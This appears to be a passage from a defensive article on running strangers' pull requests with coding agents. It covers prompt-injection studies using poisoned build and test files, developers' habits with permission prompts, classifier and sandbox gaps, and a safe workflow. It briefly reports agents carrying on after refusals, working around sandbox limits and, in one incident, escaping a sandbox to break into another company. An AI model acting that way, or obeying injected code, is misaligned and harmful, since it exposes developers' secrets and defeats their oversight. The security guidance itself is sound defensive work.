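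For the installation job, the researchers put the malicious code in the build configuration. Among runs in which the agent had read the poisoned file, it raised an alarm in 36% of the installation jobs but only 11% of the test jobs. It seems to have been more inclined to check configuration than tests, which it treated as something to run. The same ranking held for the other combinations they tried, including Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6, which was the most resistant.

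The wording of the request mattered much less. Very short, vague requests reduced the odds of a successful attack by about 29%, but the margin of error runs from 2% to 49%. The researchers also chose their three unusual styles of request because those styles had stood out in a trial on part of the same benchmark, and choosing them that way can make a small effect look larger than it is.

Zhu and colleagues give two conflicting explanations for why vague requests were safer. In one place they suggest that a vague request makes the agent explore more and come across the poisoned files. In another they describe an agent that never reached the malicious code because it ran only two test commands, where a clear request had led to six. The second explanation fits better, because vague requests didn't produce more warnings. If it's right, vague requests protect developers only because the agent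 does less work, and developers would do better to choose a smaller job.

Adding security rules to the agent's instructions, such as a ban on running unverified code, led to more warnings but no clear drop in successful attacks. The warning often came after the code had run.

### Whether developers read permission prompts

None of these tests included a person who could refuse permission. In principle, a permission prompt would have let the developer stop the script, but only if the developer read the prompt.

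*From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents. About half said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote. Yet 61% of these careful reviewers often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, compared with 67% of the other developers, a difference that could easily be chance. Of all the developers, 36% often approved access to the internet and outside services without close review, the highest share for any type of action, and 21% did so for reading secrets, the lowest. An agent working on outside code on a laptop full of secrets already has two parts of what Willison calls the lethal trifecta, untrusted content and private data, and internet access adds the third, a way to send that data out.

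Of the developers who were aware of a security or privacy incident or a worrying practice, 70% often approved some type of action without close review, compared with 43% of those who weren't. The gap remained after Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, which matters because heavy users might both hear of more incidents and approve more requests. This doesn't show that reading about incidents makes developers careless, since some of them may watch the agent's output and interrupt it instead.

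Developers who inspected the changed lines of code were less likely to allow four risky types of action, including reading sensitive files and running destructive commands.

In *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) asked what makes people grant or refuse an agent's request. They interviewed 18 practitioners and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Nearly all (98%) were more willing to grant read-only access, and 82% were more willing to grant requests in an isolated environment. Two thirds were less willing if the request didn't fit the task. The survey also found that 62% would never give an agent sensitive data and 56% would never give it administrator rights.

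These are sensible rules of thumb, but the 0DIN attack would have satisfied most of them. The command fitted the task, appeared in the setup notes and needed no special rights. Read-only access is also enough to obtain a key.

People also get tired of reviewing requests. Only 48% said they read them carefully, and a third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that clicking on something every ten seconds defeats the point of being faster. Another wouldn't read anything with three hours to deliver. If a person refuses a request, the agent may look for another way to proceed. One interviewee turned down several requests from Codex, which then stopped asking and carried on, and the interviewee couldn't tell whether it was still respecting the refusals.

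Both groups relied on volunteers describing their own behavior. Wu and colleagues recruited through LinkedIn, personal referrals and a paid survey site. They kept 203 of 583 submissions after screening out careless and suspicious ones, and 64% of the remaining respondents lived in the United States. Salerno and colleagues recruited through professional contacts and social media, and more than half of their survey sample worked in Sweden or Brazil. Approving a familiar command without much thought can also be reasonable. Most importantly, neither group specifically measured attitudes to outside pull requests. Developers may be more careful with a stranger's code than with their own, or they may bring the same habits to it.

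### What people catch when somebody tests them

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission prompts. That rate alone is weak evidence that users approve prompts without reading them, because most commands are harmless. Users also reject 39% of the plans Claude presents, so they evidently read some of what they are shown.

The company therefore had an outside firm give 1,053 paid testers a coding session in which one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This matches what developers told Salerno and colleagues about fatigue, but most testers missed the dangerous command even early in a session.

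*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) studied people without a software background doing everyday tasks such as email and payments. Participants who were asked to approve every action let through about 40% of the actions that went beyond what they had requested, after only 18 prompts. Those who set standing rules first let through about 60%, mostly because they chose "ask me" for nearly every rule and then said yes. Developers on their own machines might do better, since the participants weren't working on their own projects and had nothing of their own to lose.

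Anthropic's alternative is auto mode, in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those it flags as dangerous. It blocked 937 of the same 1,053 dangerous commands (89%). The testers had refused six of the 116 it allowed, so having a person review the commands the classifier allowed would have raised the total blocked to 943 and still let 110 through.

Anthropic sells the product, chose the dangerous commands and has an interest in fewer interruptions. The classifier also relies on the information available to it, which in the 0DIN demonstration showed a documented setup command. In a separate test by Trajectory Labs, all 720 injection attempts against three Claude models in auto mode failed, but those attacks were written for an older model. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code*, which introduced the feature, recommended using it in isolated environments.

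A permission prompt is a poor last defense against a stranger's code, and AI Now's doubts about human oversight look justified here. Automatic checks do better but still miss about one dangerous command in ten.

### Local sandboxes

A sandbox works even when nobody is watching, but many developers don't use one. In an informal survey reported in *SideKernel* (Prasakis, 2026), fewer than 40% of 68 agent users did. The figure is only a rough indication because the respondents came largely from the author's network and university. Setting up the environment and sharing files with it were among the main obstacles.

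Claude Code has a sandbox built in, but a developer who switches it on may get less protection than expected. Anthropic's *Sandboxing* described these defaults in May 2026:

| Default | Safer choice for a stranger's code |
|---|---|
| Commands can write only in the project folder but read almost the whole computer | Block reading of the home folder, except for the project |
| If the sandbox can't start, commands run without it after a warning | Make Claude Code stop instead |
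| Claude may ask to retry a blocked command outside the sandbox | Switch this option off |
| A new internet address triggers a prompt | Allow a short fixed list and block the rest |

Arrange Act Assert recommends, as a minimum, a newer setting that blocks named credential files and removes secret environment variables before each command. The sandbox still covers only shell commands and the programs they start, while Claude's own file tools follow the permission rules. Allowing access to a site as broad as GitHub also leaves a way to send data out.

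Putting the whole harness inside a container or a virtual machine is simpler. Containers share the kernel, the core of the operating system, with the rest of the computer, so an attacker who finds a flaw in the kernel can get out. A virtual machine has its own kernel, and Prasakis and NVIDIA both prefer virtual machines for agents. NVIDIA says the extra computing time is often small compared with the time spent waiting for the model. For developers who find even a container too heavy, *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) describes a Linux sandbox that adds about 5 milliseconds at startup.

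Most of the effort in sandboxing goes into upkeep. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls sandboxing "safe but high-maintenance" because somebody has to configure each new capability. Docker, which many projects need for their tests, doesn't run inside Claude Code's sandbox.

### Trying out a pull request in four steps

Suppose a maintainer of the date library wants to know whether a stranger's new parser works. The maintainer has to run the code to find out. If a summary were enough, the maintainer could give the diff to a model without tools and download nothing.

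The maintainer reads the diff on GitHub, including the raw text, before any agent opens the folder. Files that run or steer something need the closest reading: agent configuration, instruction files, hooks, installation scripts and tests. Any line that downloads text and executes it is a reason to stop. Inspection takes some minutes for a pull request of a few dozen lines. It could take days for a whole unfamiliar project, so a developer would have to read only the files that run during setup and accept that they may miss something.

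To isolate the code, the maintainer downloads the pull request into a fresh virtual machine that can't see the laptop's home folder. The harness and its configuration files also stay inside the virtual machine. It holds no login keys, cloud credentials or publishing tokens, only a separate model key with a low spending limit. It can connect only to the model and the package registry. With these limits, the command in the 0DIN demonstration might still have arrived through DNS, but it couldn't have connected back to the attacker, and there would have been little to steal.

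Most of the work in this step is the initial setup. If that takes four hours and the maintainer uses it for one pull request a week, it comes to about five minutes per pull request over a year, plus repairs when a tool needs a file or an address it can't reach. A vendor's hosted sandbox saves most of that work, but the maintainer has to trust the vendor's isolation. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* explains that the company's hosted sandbox keeps the real GitHub credential outside and uses a proxy to check that the agent pushes only to the agreed branch.

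No sandbox is perfect. Prasakis points to the OpenAI agents that escaped theirs by exploiting a chain of flaws and then broke into Hugging Face. A stranger's pull request is much less likely to contain anything that capable, but the incident is a good reason to keep the virtual machine software up to date.

Inside the sandbox, the maintainer can switch off most prompts, since the worst commands can now destroy only a copy. It helps to install the packages first, then block every network connection except the one to the model before running the tests, which were the riskiest job in Zhu and colleagues' experiment. The researchers counted an attack as successful only if the secret reached a server, so a blocked connection would have stopped the attacks. However, tests that need the internet will fail, and somebody has to work out whether the code or the sandbox caused the failure. The agent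 may also spend time and model use trying to get around a limit.

**Checking what leaves the sandbox.** The agent's report and any code it wrote come from a machine that ran a stranger's program, so the maintainer treats both as outside code. It's safest to copy out only a patch, a text file listing the changes, rather than the whole folder, which may contain new hooks or settings that the laptop's own tools would run or apply. The maintainer reads the patch, applies it to a clean copy and pushes the result from outside the sandbox with the usual credentials. If the report includes a command to run on the laptop, the maintainer checks it as carefully as one from the contributor.

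Reading the changes can take longer than everything else together. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 55% of developers found large changes by agents difficult to review, so it helps to ask the agent for a small one. Afterwards the maintainer deletes the virtual machine, because anything an attacker left there would otherwise still be there during the next pull request. The next one starts with a new machine and a fresh installation of the packages.
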